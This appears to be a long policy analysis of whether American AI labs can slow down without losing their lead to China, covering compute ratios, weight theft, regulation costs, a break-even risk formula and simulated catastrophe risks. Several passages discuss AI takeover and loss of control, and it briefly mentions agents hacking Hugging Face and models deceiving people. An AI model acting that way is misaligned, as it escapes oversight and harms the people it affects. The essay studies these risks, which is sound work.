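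Avoiding such setbacks could offset a mild slowdown. If careful work saved a lab four weeks of stoppages a year, the lab could work about 8% more slowly and still make the same progress. Avoiding three months of setbacks would offset a 25% slowdown. It's much harder to believe that avoided setbacks would offset a 50% slowdown. A slower lab would also still have incidents if its test environments were badly secured.

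Theft is a bigger worry. The weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 would fit on a single hard drive, and stealing them could erase an 8-month lead in a day.

Lifland and colleagues point out that a slower pace would leave China less capable models and worse algorithms to steal, and give the labs more time to protect them. But Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that the labs would probably also need government help to withstand a state's hackers.

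The writer Rohit Krishnan is less worried. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Krishnan's reply to Alexander on Strange Loop Canon, points out that weights are worth billions and that labs already guard them accordingly. It also finds little sign that Chinese progress depends on stealing them. Both points are fair, but their commercial value mainly gives a lab reason to keep weights from competitors and criminals, and keeping out a determined state costs a lot more. A government that had stolen a model would also be unlikely to announce it.

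Theft does less damage to a lead in compute. A thief can copy a model but not the chips that run it, so the United States could still run far more copies. By the equations used above, if the leading American lab lost its lead but kept its present chip advantage and worked at full speed, it could be about 4 months ahead again after a year.

### If China pools its chips, or the controls fail

The first of three objections Parrack considers is that China could pool its compute while the United States can't. CSIS makes a similar point in its paper on export controls, arguing that national totals are the wrong measure because China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match the American frontier. CSIS used the largest American training cluster at the time, about 100,000 chips, as the target. It thought China could already match that and might keep up as clusters grew to between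 300,000 and 500,000 chips.

Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's better chips, so China has roughly reached the original target. But Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of more than a million H100s. The American advantage is bigger when measured by the largest sites than by national totals. CSIS expected China's approach to stop working once a frontier model needed millions of chips, which it thought would happen by 2030.

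Pooling all of China's compute in a single national project would be more dangerous. If China has a ninth of America's compute, that project would have more than any American lab with less than 11% of the American total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the leading AI chips' computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. But the American cloud companies rent chips to many customers, so a fully pooled China might come close to the leading American lab and leave it no room to slow down. Beijing would have to take chips away from Alibaba, ByteDance and their customers, which would work against its policy of spreading AI through the economy, so it probably wouldn't do this short of a national emergency.

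Export controls might also fail while American labs are slowing down. If the ratio of American to Chinese computing power fell from nine to two, and the ratio between leading labs fell in proportion, a leading Chinese lab would have about 1.3 times the compute of an American one. That would take years of loosely controlled exports, because the United States starts with a much larger stock. If it happened, American labs would struggle to stay ahead even at full speed.

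Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident, because nobody realised how good the latest Chinese model was. Parrack's point about running nine times as many copies applies here too, and an American lab could rebuild a 4-month lead in a year. Both replies depend on the United States keeping its chip advantage, so the possibility that export controls fail is the most serious of the three objections.

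### Do safety rules cost 1% or much more?

Alexander and Krishnan debated a narrower question than pacing, whether ordinary safety laws would make the United States lose its lead. Alexander looked at bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and tell the government if they could. Two non-profits that run similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, cost perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year to operate. Alexander allowed $25 million for testing at a big company, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train GPT-6, so testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost.

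People at the labs told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1%. Outside audits and location tracking for chips, the likely next demands, might add another 1%. Together, these would reduce a tenfold lead in compute to 9.8-fold. By the square-root rule, a lab with 2% less compute works 1% more slowly, so it loses less than four days a year.

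Alexander added that the rules might even help the United States compete. Data centres that can contain a rogue AI can also keep out spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. A small rule now might also prevent one written in a panic after an accident.

Krishnan agreed with most of this but not with the calculation, because a company can't keep its compliance work separate from everything else it does. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but Krishnan thinks the department slows the business by far more than that. Engineers have to wait for approvals, rules accumulate and are hard to repeal, and talented recruits may prefer employers with less paperwork. Alexander also assumed that China cares mainly about applying AI, but Krishnan pointed out that Beijing could change its priorities quickly.

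Krishnan is probably right about the direction, but the Facebook example shows the size of a department, not how much it slows anyone down. If the true slowdown were 20%, ten times Alexander's figure, an American lab would still do research about 1.5 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, but diffusion would gradually reduce its 8-month lead to about 4.6 months. Extra chips can't fully make up for that loss, because they don't make an approval arrive any sooner.

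Neither figure measures how much ground the United States would lose to China by pacing. Alexander was writing about disclosure and testing, and accepted that China would be a relevant concern if rules became strong enough to slow American AI substantially. The 2026 proposals are meant to slow it that much, so quoting the 1% in their defence would be a mistake.

### If algorithms matter more than chips

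Evidence from Anthropic complicates the case for relying on America's compute lead. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the statement covers only "most" models.

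10^26 operations is not a lot by 2026 standards. If Horinger's chips ran at 40% of their full speed, a typical rate for large training runs, the site could do that much work in about five weeks. At the low end of Cottier and Bye's range, it would need less than three months. So China has the hardware to train a model like most of the 2026 Claude models, but it mainly lacks the knowledge of how to train one so efficiently.

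This weakens the argument that American labs can use their compute to stay ahead by training bigger models. It weakens Parrack's version less, which is about the speed of research. Labs find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also models algorithmic progress as partly a product of investment in compute. Some discoveries help only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts the compute needed for large models by a factor of 10 to 50, while some other innovations did nothing for small models or made them worse.

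Better algorithms do shorten the time that a given compute lead is worth. If the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls threefold each year, a country with a ninth of the chips can train today's best model in two years. The faster the fall, the shorter the wait:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Worth of a 9-fold lead | Worth of a 3.5-fold lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 24 months | 14 months |
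| 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 5 months |
| 60-fold | 6 months | 4 months |

The threefold figure is an older estimate for pretraining alone, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found about sixfold. The last two rows show the range in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) from MIRI, an AI safety institute. It covers the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. Alexander estimated that a tenfold lead amounts to one to two years, which fits only the slower rates.

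These figures assume that the follower gets the better algorithms and the leader stands still, but normally the leader uses those algorithms too. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of cheaper training. More people can reach a given capability, and those with the most compute can reach a higher one. A slowdown weakens the second effect but not the first, so a lead in chips loses value faster when the leader isn't using it.

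Kaplan's disclosure also affects how a slowdown should work, because a limit on the size of training runs would barely slow a lab that gets most of its gains from better methods. Larsen and Dean's cap on all capability research suits such a lab better. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discuss limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, though Kaplan warns that using it this way has drawbacks.

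### Which slowdowns the lead can pay for

American labs could put more of their computing power into safety and still keep most of their lead. Moving a tenth of a lab's research chips from capabilities to safety would slow its progress by about 5%, and an 8-month lead would settle at about 7 months. Labs could keep this up for as long as the American chip advantage lasts, which is at least until 2028 if the forecasts for Huawei are right.

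Halving the chips used for capability research is sustainable for a year or two. The lead would fall to about 5.5 months after the first year and 4.2 after the second. A cut to the Chinese lab's level, or to Larsen and Dean's 15%, looks sustainable for about a year, and only if American labs can protect their weights meanwhile. After that, one good Chinese release, or a few months' delay in noticing it, could erase the remaining lead. These estimates assume steady rates of progress, and a slowdown would be riskier if AI greatly accelerated research.

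A complete halt is different, because idle chips produce no research. The compute lead would help American labs recover afterwards, but it wouldn't stop Chinese labs from catching up in about a year. The waiting period Amodei wants is in between, since a company could keep all its chips busy with older models while it waited to use the new one.

Tighter chip controls would let American labs keep more of their lead in each of these slowdowns. If the November rule halved the speed of Chinese labs' own research, as Moonshot's reported forecast suggests it might, an American lab that kept only 29% of its research chips on capabilities would be 6.3 months ahead after a year, compared with 4 months otherwise. Its lead would then settle at about 4.6 months instead of shrinking towards zero.

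## What could China do with the lead?

A lead of a few months would probably give China a serious but temporary advantage in hacking and espionage, though not the power to dominate the United States. A lead of a year or more would be much more dangerous, especially if AI was rapidly improving itself by then. The harm from losing the lead in a one-sided slowdown therefore depends on how far ahead China got and how long it stayed there.

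Losing the lead in AI models to China would be serious only if China's lead lasted long enough to use, could be converted into military, economic or political power, and was hard to reverse. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough technological and other advantages to "achieve complete world domination". Much of the debate is about whether AI could give any country such an advantage, but China could do a lot of harm with a much smaller one.

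### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's policy paper from May describes two versions of 2028. In the better one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. If an American lab released a model with the impact of Mythos Preview that year, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies would use the time to set rules for AI, and the United States would have more leverage over Beijing on safety and trade.

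In the worse scenario, Chinese models are still a few months behind, but China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers break into more critical infrastructure around the world. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries and offer cheap models that are good enough, giving Beijing influence over those markets.

Anthropic worries most about automated repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, which has limited what they could do, and AI may remove that limit. In Xinjiang the authorities already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, and China exports such technology to other autocracies.

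Some fear that the lead would give China military power, and give it quickly. The People's Liberation Army is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and Anthropic expects a government to field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Amodei wrote in September that Chinese projects with the lead would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard (2026) quotes and disputes this passage in *The Race to What?*.

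Some of these harms don't require a Chinese lead. To automate repression at home, Beijing needs models that are good enough, but they don't have to be better than American ones. It will probably get them whether or not American labs slow down, and a slowdown might even delay them by leaving Chinese labs less to copy. Sales abroad also depend heavily on price, which is why China does well in Anthropic's worse scenario without leading. Hacking and weapons are better reasons to worry about who is ahead, because their value depends on what the other side can defend against.

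### How a short lead could become permanent

A lead of a few months would matter far more if it grew by itself. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out how this might happen without a war. At present, economies grow roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could invest its output in more of them, which would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. A simple version is

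Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k sets the pace. The larger economy accelerates sooner. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, and they neither trade nor copy each other. By the time the first has grown tenfold, the second has grown only 2.5-fold, and the first has 86% of the total.

A country would need more than half of world output to do this, because otherwise other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%, or China past half if China led instead. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also discusses whether AI could make countries' economies diverge as industrialisation did.

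The main obstacle to China using an AI lead to outgrow the rest of the world is that other countries could copy its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the leading country, AI companies would compete to sell abroad, and buyers could take a new robot apart to see how it works. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. For China, that would mean giving up many of its exports.

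A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to get harder during an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. Soon no human would know the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit. If nobody attacks the leading country or imposes a severe trade embargo on it, the commenter thinks a head start of years would definitely be enough for even a small country to outgrow the rest of the world, and a head start of months might be enough.

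Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models the contest between copying and compounding. The model follows the gap in the quality of two blocs' AI and the gap in how widely they use it. Leaving out limits on hardware and the initial head start, the two equations are

change in quality gap = λₓ × quality gap + β × usage gap

change in usage gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × usage gap

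λₓ and λ_z are negative if each gap would shrink on its own, as the follower copies and adopts the technology. β measures how much the AI improves when it is used more widely, and ρ measures how much its use grows when the AI improves. Even when both λs are negative, the gaps keep growing if β × ρ is larger than λₓ × λ_z.

In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps would shrink at about 20% a year on their own, but the feedbacks, β and ρ, are both 0.9. The lead grows because the product of the feedbacks, 0.81, is far more than the product of the two rates of shrinkage, 0.04. In another example, the gaps would shrink at 25% a year and the feedbacks are only 0.05 and 0.1, so the lead fades. Widespread use of AI, which Beijing's AI policy aims for, could therefore be enough to make a lead permanent, even if AI doesn't improve itself.

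But nobody has measured these feedbacks. Sytsma lets β and ρ each vary from 0 to 1, and most combinations in that range make the gaps grow. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and stays under control. It shows that a lasting economic lead is possible but gives little basis for judging how likely one is.

### Lead in what?

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, and an American company's lead in September might be gone by October. Bauschard would ask whether a lead works outside a benchmark, defeats the other side's countermeasures, can be used at scale, and will last past the next release.

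Turning a better model into drones still requires minerals, factories, electricity and trained military units, which is a good reason not to treat a model ranking as a measure of national power. But China already has a deep robotics supply chain and is adding electricity generation quickly, so it might convert a lead in models into weapons more easily than the United States could convert a lead of the same length. China's main constraint would be its shortage of chips to run the models.

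Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead could be decisive. If AI progress came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Getting far enough ahead would be hard because the follower could distil the leader's models, steal their weights or sabotage its data centres. They cite a five-level cybersecurity scale on which AI companies are generally at level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would stop the best-resourced state hackers. If China led, the United States could use the same methods against it.

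Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer the argument that an intelligence explosion might put the leader far ahead. They reply that such rapid progress would make loss of control more likely, and a government that can't control its AI can't use it to dominate anyone. This is a reason to doubt a Chinese victory, but not a comforting one, because it depends on a greater risk of losing control of AI.

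Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. To dominate the United States militarily, China would have to reduce the expected damage from American retaliation to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that this would take several difficult technical achievements together, which might include finding American submarines or building a missile defence that almost nothing gets through. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would frustrate even a superintelligence. They are less sure, and compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

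### Three months or eighteen

China could probably turn an AI lead into power fastest through hacking, because hacking needs no factories. Mythos Preview can find software flaws and chain them into an attack on its own. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025. At that rate, three months of searching would find nearly as many flaws as five years of ordinary work, although the rate would fall as the easy flaws ran out.

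If a Chinese lab had built such a model first and Beijing had kept it for its own hackers, the consequences would have depended heavily on how soon an American lab caught up.

| | Three-month Chinese lead | Eighteen-month Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|
| Better Chinese models in the meantime | One at most | Several |
| American defenders | Soon find many of the same flaws with their own model | Keep patching with weaker tools |
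| China's likely gain | Stolen data and some hidden access | Access to many critical systems, ready for a crisis |
| American recovery | Months of searching and cleaning up | Possibly years, including replacing systems that nobody can trust |

A three-month lead would be long enough for a very damaging round of espionage, and patching a flaw doesn't return stolen data or remove a hacker already inside. But China would have little time to build on its success. With an eighteen-month lead, it could keep replacing the access that defenders found and closed. It could also steal American model weights and chip designs, which might lengthen the lead.

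There is some evidence from the opposite case, in which the United States leads. By September, more than six months after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview, no Chinese model had matched its estimated score. A Chinese security analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Yet this lead gave Washington no visible power to dictate terms to Beijing. The evidence is weak, because Anthropic released the model to selected partners to fix software, and secret government use might not be visible. Still, it counts against the idea that a few months' lead in a dangerous capability automatically brings dominance.

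### Might the country behind strike first?

A large lead could itself cause a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have sometimes attacked first when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and an AI race could give China or the United States the same motive. Bauschard says that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought US companies were close to AGI, it might attack American interests, disrupt American AI work or move against Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

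*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. Anthropic, by contrast, expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Both views could be right at different times. China might be tempted to attack the United States just before it gained such an advantage, but might not dare to afterwards.

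Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China would strike. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the American programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. However, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The first reason has also weakened now that the Party's theory journal has warned about an intelligence explosion. Patell and Guest report that researchers' estimates of the likelihood of preventive war vary widely, so any confident figure is suspect.

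This danger exists even if a decisive advantage is impossible, as long as Beijing believes one might be possible. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that Washington show restraint, for instance by promising publicly not to threaten other countries' survival and writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow. Such promises are hard to believe because the gains from breaking one could exceed any penalty, and a later president might have different aims.

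But Beijing wouldn't need complete reassurance. It would have to think that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. If it gave each of these a one in three chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of all three would be about 4%. Convincing Beijing that the chance of the last was only one in ten would reduce the combined chance to about 1%.

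A one-sided slowdown that left the United States slightly ahead would give China less reason to strike first. If the slowdown put China well ahead, the United States would be the one tempted to strike. Near parity has its own risks, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and both sides might expect to win a war. The danger of a first strike is therefore a reason to avoid an overwhelming lead by either country.

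### What the two camps assume

Much of the disagreement comes down to how fast AI would speed up military technology. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". It compares this to the Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army. How long a lead in AI would have to be to match that depends on the pace:

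| Pace of military technology, compared with today | 3-month lead | 8-month lead | 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.25 years | 0.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 times as fast | 2.5 years | 7 years | 15 years |
| 40 times as fast | 10 years | 27 years | 60 years |

Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that, without an agreement to slow down, AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade (the middle row). Even at that pace, an 18-month lead falls short of the Gulf War gap, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Expecting dominance from a lead of a few months means assuming a much greater acceleration that reaches factories and armies as well as software.

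Aschenbrenner also wanted a "healthy lead" so that the United States could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this depends on China not attacking first and on Washington caring enough about safety to use the lead that way. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States.

Another difference is whether AI would stay obedient. Bauschard accuses Amodei of warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Party. This is a little unfair, because Amodei presents Chinese dominance as the danger that remains if Chinese labs avoid losing control. But the more likely one thinks loss of control is, the less it matters which government expected to benefit from AI.

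Finally, the camps differ on how bad it is to fall behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this with a table of payoffs, where only the order of the numbers matters. These are the results for the United States:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 1 |

One analysis first gave the United States a payoff of 4 for racing alone and 2 if both countries race, which made racing the better choice whatever China did. It then lowered the 2 to 1 because a race increases the risk of catastrophe, and the 4 to 3 because winning may not bring dominance. With these payoffs, racing gains the United States nothing if China holds back but is still the better choice if China races. The analysis takes no position on what the United States should do if it were certain that China would race.

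They left the score for a one-sided slowdown at 0. This is hard to justify, because if winning brings less power than people expect, losing should usually do less harm too. Raising that score above 1, the score for both sides racing, would make holding back the better choice even if China races. Whether it should be that high depends on how dangerous the race is and what China could do with the lead.

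## Would a one-sided slowdown make catastrophe more or less likely?

A one-sided slowdown probably makes catastrophe less likely if it is mild enough for the United States to keep its lead and if the labs use the time for safety research. If the slowdown puts China ahead, the answer depends on whether a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than a Western lead without a slowdown, and people have good reasons to disagree about that.

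### The break-even chance

A rough comparison needs only three probabilities. Let w be the risk of catastrophe if Western labs lead and don't slow down, w′ the risk if they slow down and still lead, and c the risk if China leads. If p is the chance that slowing down costs the West its lead, the total risk with a slowdown is

p × c + (1 − p) × w′

Slowing helps if this is less than w. When c is larger than w′, that means

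p < (w − w′) / (c − w′)

The fraction is the gain from slowing if the West keeps its lead, divided by how much worse things get if it loses the lead after slowing.

Suppose w is 20%, w′ is 12% and c is 30%. Slowing cuts the risk by 8 points, but losing the lead after slowing adds 18, so slowing helps if the chance of losing the lead is below 8/18, or about 44%. If c is only 20%, the same as for an unslowed West, the threshold is 8/8, so slowing helps unless losing the lead is certain. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the three risks. The table shows how much the threshold changes with them.

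| Unslowed West (w) | Slowed West (w′) | Chinese lead (c) | Slowing helps if the chance of losing the lead is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 20% | 100% |
| 20% | 12% | 30% | 44% |
| 20% | 12% | 60% | 17% |
| 20% | 18% | 30% | 17% |
| 75% | 40% | 100% | 58% |
| 2% | 1% | 10% | 11% |

In a worked example by Lifland and colleagues, racing from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and strict risk limits reduce this to about 40% if the United States stays ahead of China. If racing is that dangerous even with the United States ahead, a Chinese lead can't be much worse. Even if a Chinese lead made catastrophe certain, slowing down would lower the overall risk as long as the chance of losing the lead by doing so was below 58%.

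The last row is closer to the view of someone who thinks Western AI is fairly safe and mostly fears Chinese power. For that person, even an 11% chance of losing the lead is too high. So much of the disagreement about slowing down is about how dangerous AI is regardless of who controls it.

The formula assumes that the West would certainly keep its lead if it didn't slow down. If it had a 10% chance of losing the lead anyway, the risk without a slowdown in the first example would be 21% instead of 20%, and the threshold would rise from 44% to 50%.

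Based on the catch-up estimates above, the West would probably keep its lead after a partial slowdown of a few months but would almost certainly lose it in a two-year halt. If c is 30%, the partial slowdown is worth the risk, but the halt is not.

### What Gan's simulations found

Gan uses the same model that produced the catch-up times to simulate the risk of catastrophe. In the simulation, using a capable AI system carries some risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks.

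In the model, AI comes to surpass human scientists during an 18-month takeoff. The estimated chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race through the takeoff, 29% if the United States alone pauses for 12 months and uses its research chips for safety work, and 27% if China pauses too.

The table gives the results for several American policies while China keeps racing. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

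| American policy | Global risk | From American AI | From Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 12-month pause, research chips moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| 12-month pause, all chips serving customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Full-speed research, 25% of compute for safety | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
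| Research only with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| A ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% |

Most of the benefit of the pause comes from the safety research. Under Gan's formulas, moving the research chips to safety makes American labs learn roughly 2.2 times as fast, and a year of this reduces the danger at every later level of capability by almost 90%. A pause in which the labs only serve customers reduces global risk by 9 points. Raising safety research to 25% of compute, without slowing capability research, reduces it by 23 points.

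Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise treats restraint as one of several things safe development needs, along with safety progress and good risk evaluation.

The fall from 80% to 29% is not independent evidence that a pause would work, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from American AI from 75% to 40%. Those figures come from Lifland and colleagues' example. Somebody who expects a year of safety research to achieve little should expect much less from the pause. When Gan used a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, a race between the two countries carried a 28% risk.

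The last two rows of the table are more surprising. If China didn't exist, a ceiling on monthly risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and allowing only older models in research would lower it to 68%. With China racing, both rules would raise global risk above the 80% of an unrestricted race. They would let China draw close near the end, when each month is most dangerous, so both countries would run very dangerous systems for months.

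Amodei's waiting period, a milder version of the rule about older models, should have a smaller effect in either direction.

### Does the danger end when one country finishes?

All of these results assume that once one country reaches the final level of capability, the danger from the other country's AI ends. Gan suggests that the winner might intervene defensively, but presents this as an assumption and not as something the model shows. The model also assumes that Chinese labs learn about safety at half the normal American rate. The benefit of a pause depends heavily on both assumptions:

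| Assumption | Both race | United States pauses for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| First arrival ends the danger; China learns at half the American rate | 80% | 29% |
| Both countries finish; China learns at half the rate | 99% | 94% |
| Both finish; China learns at the full rate | 94% | 62% |
| Both finish; China learns at half the rate and adopts half of American safety progress | 94% | 47% |

If China must also go through the dangerous period and learns slowly, an American pause reduces the risk by only 5 points. Most of the danger then comes from Chinese AI, which the pause does little to make safer. If China adopts half of what American labs learn about safety, the same pause reduces the risk by 47 points. That difference is a good reason to publish safety research, even for someone who cares only about American security.

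The finding that some safety rules backfire also depends on the assumption that the danger ends once the first country finishes. If both countries finish, the risk of catastrophe is 97% under the rule about older models and 99% under the ceiling, compared with 99% in a race, so neither rule makes things worse. In that case, the slowest American pace that still keeps the lead has the lowest risk in Gan's comparison of policies, at 67%. It leaves China less to copy, so Chinese labs have longer to learn about safety before their AI becomes dangerous.

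The first arrival is unlikely to end the danger completely, because the winner would need to control its own AI and then use it to stop or protect against a nuclear-armed rival's. But assuming that the first arrival would not reduce the danger at all is also extreme. A country with much better AI could probably defend itself against some of what a rival's AI might do, and could share ways of making the rival's AI safer. The benefit of a one-sided pause is probably well below the 51 points in the first row and above the 5 points in the second.

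### Should the United States save its lead for later?

A slowdown can do harm even if the United States stays ahead throughout. Carl Shulman, an influential researcher on the effects of superhuman AI, argued this in a comment on *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post. The closer the race is when AI becomes extremely capable, the less slack there is for alignment, and an American slowdown without a solid agreement uses up some of that slack in advance.

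This makes w′ in the break-even formula higher than it first appears, because American labs would reach the most dangerous period with a smaller lead and would have to hurry through it. In the first example, raising w′ from 12% to 16% would mean that slowing helps only if the chance of losing the lead is below 29%, instead of 44%.

Shulman had already told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that a pause would be "much more impactful later on". Once AI can automate its own improvement, having six months instead of two to align a system could make an enormous difference. Governments would also find it easier to act once the danger was obvious. An early voluntary pause mostly shifts influence to the companies and countries that worry least about the danger.

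Shulman compares a one-sided slowdown to nuclear disarmament. He supports both international agreements to reduce arsenals and unilateral cuts that leave a deterrent, but he would oppose NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

Another commenter replied that an American pause might slow China too, because Chinese labs copy American work. Shulman partly agreed but still expected the gap to shrink. He also thought most of the Chinese slowdown would come early, when it would matter less.

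The idea of keeping a lead and using it to pause when AI is about to become dangerous goes back at least to 2023, when Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* described it as a "surgical pause". If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West would stop for just under two years. The problem is that people may not know when AI is about to become dangerous or how long the lead is. In a comment under *What if we just didn't build AGI*, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, wrote that trying to time a pause perfectly is unrealistic.

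Amodei answers the argument for waiting by calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways. He compares studying alignment on them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that forcing labs to slow down would have seemed premature to him before agents hacked Hugging Face.

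Amodei's argument shows that safety research is useful now, which Shulman could accept. It doesn't show that a month of it is more useful now than it will be later, when researchers will have more capable models to study and to help with the work. Lifland and colleagues agree with Shulman that slowing matters most late in the process. Gan's results don't support stopping much earlier either. They put the best time to begin a one-sided pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff, which is the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and almost 15 months after that point in a 36-month takeoff.

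Still, there are good reasons to spend some of the lead early. The dangerous period may be close, as the median forecasts of Lifland's team for fully automated coding range from 2027 to 2030. A government that plans to act at that point may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached it when AI has already become more dangerous. Regulators also need practice, and labs need time to secure their weights. Part of the lead would grow back after a pause.

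Lifland's team is split on whether to begin aggressive pacing now. Some members think it would clearly help and others think it would do little or no good, but all want to start with moderate pacing. That seems right, because a small slowdown now would give up little of the lead and would show whether labs can use extra time to improve safety.

### Why permanent losses matter most to some people

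Catastrophe could mean a wave of cyberattacks that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, after which people would rebuild, or it could mean extinction, which nobody could undo. That difference matters more than almost anything else to people who count all future generations equally, often called longtermists, because nearly everyone who could ever live has not been born yet.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of such a permanent loss by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If civilisation could last a billion years, 1% of its future is 10 million years. On this view, delaying the benefits of AI by a year matters very little, and the only serious argument against slowing down is that it might make a permanent loss more likely.

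Longtermists usually worry about three such losses:

- Extinction ends the future outright.
- Loss of control might leave people alive, but they could no longer correct the AI's mistakes or choose their own future.
- Lasting authoritarian rule would leave people in charge, but only a few of them, with no way for the rest to remove them.

Past dictatorships have ended, so an AI-powered one might not last either. Shulman's example is the Soviet Union, which collapsed after Mikhail Gorbachev, who doubted much of the system, rose to the top and refused to hold it together by force. But a regime that used AI to measure loyalty could keep anyone like Gorbachev from being promoted.

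In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe and fears that a world government powerful enough to enforce a global ban could lead to it. A one-sided slowdown doesn't need a world government, so it largely avoids that danger.

Longtermists should therefore leave most of the damage from a brief Chinese lead out of c. Stolen data and hacked power stations would be serious, but countries can recover from them. A lead of a few months probably wouldn't let China impose its system on the world, though a much longer one might. The longtermist case for a short slowdown is therefore clearer than the case for a long one.

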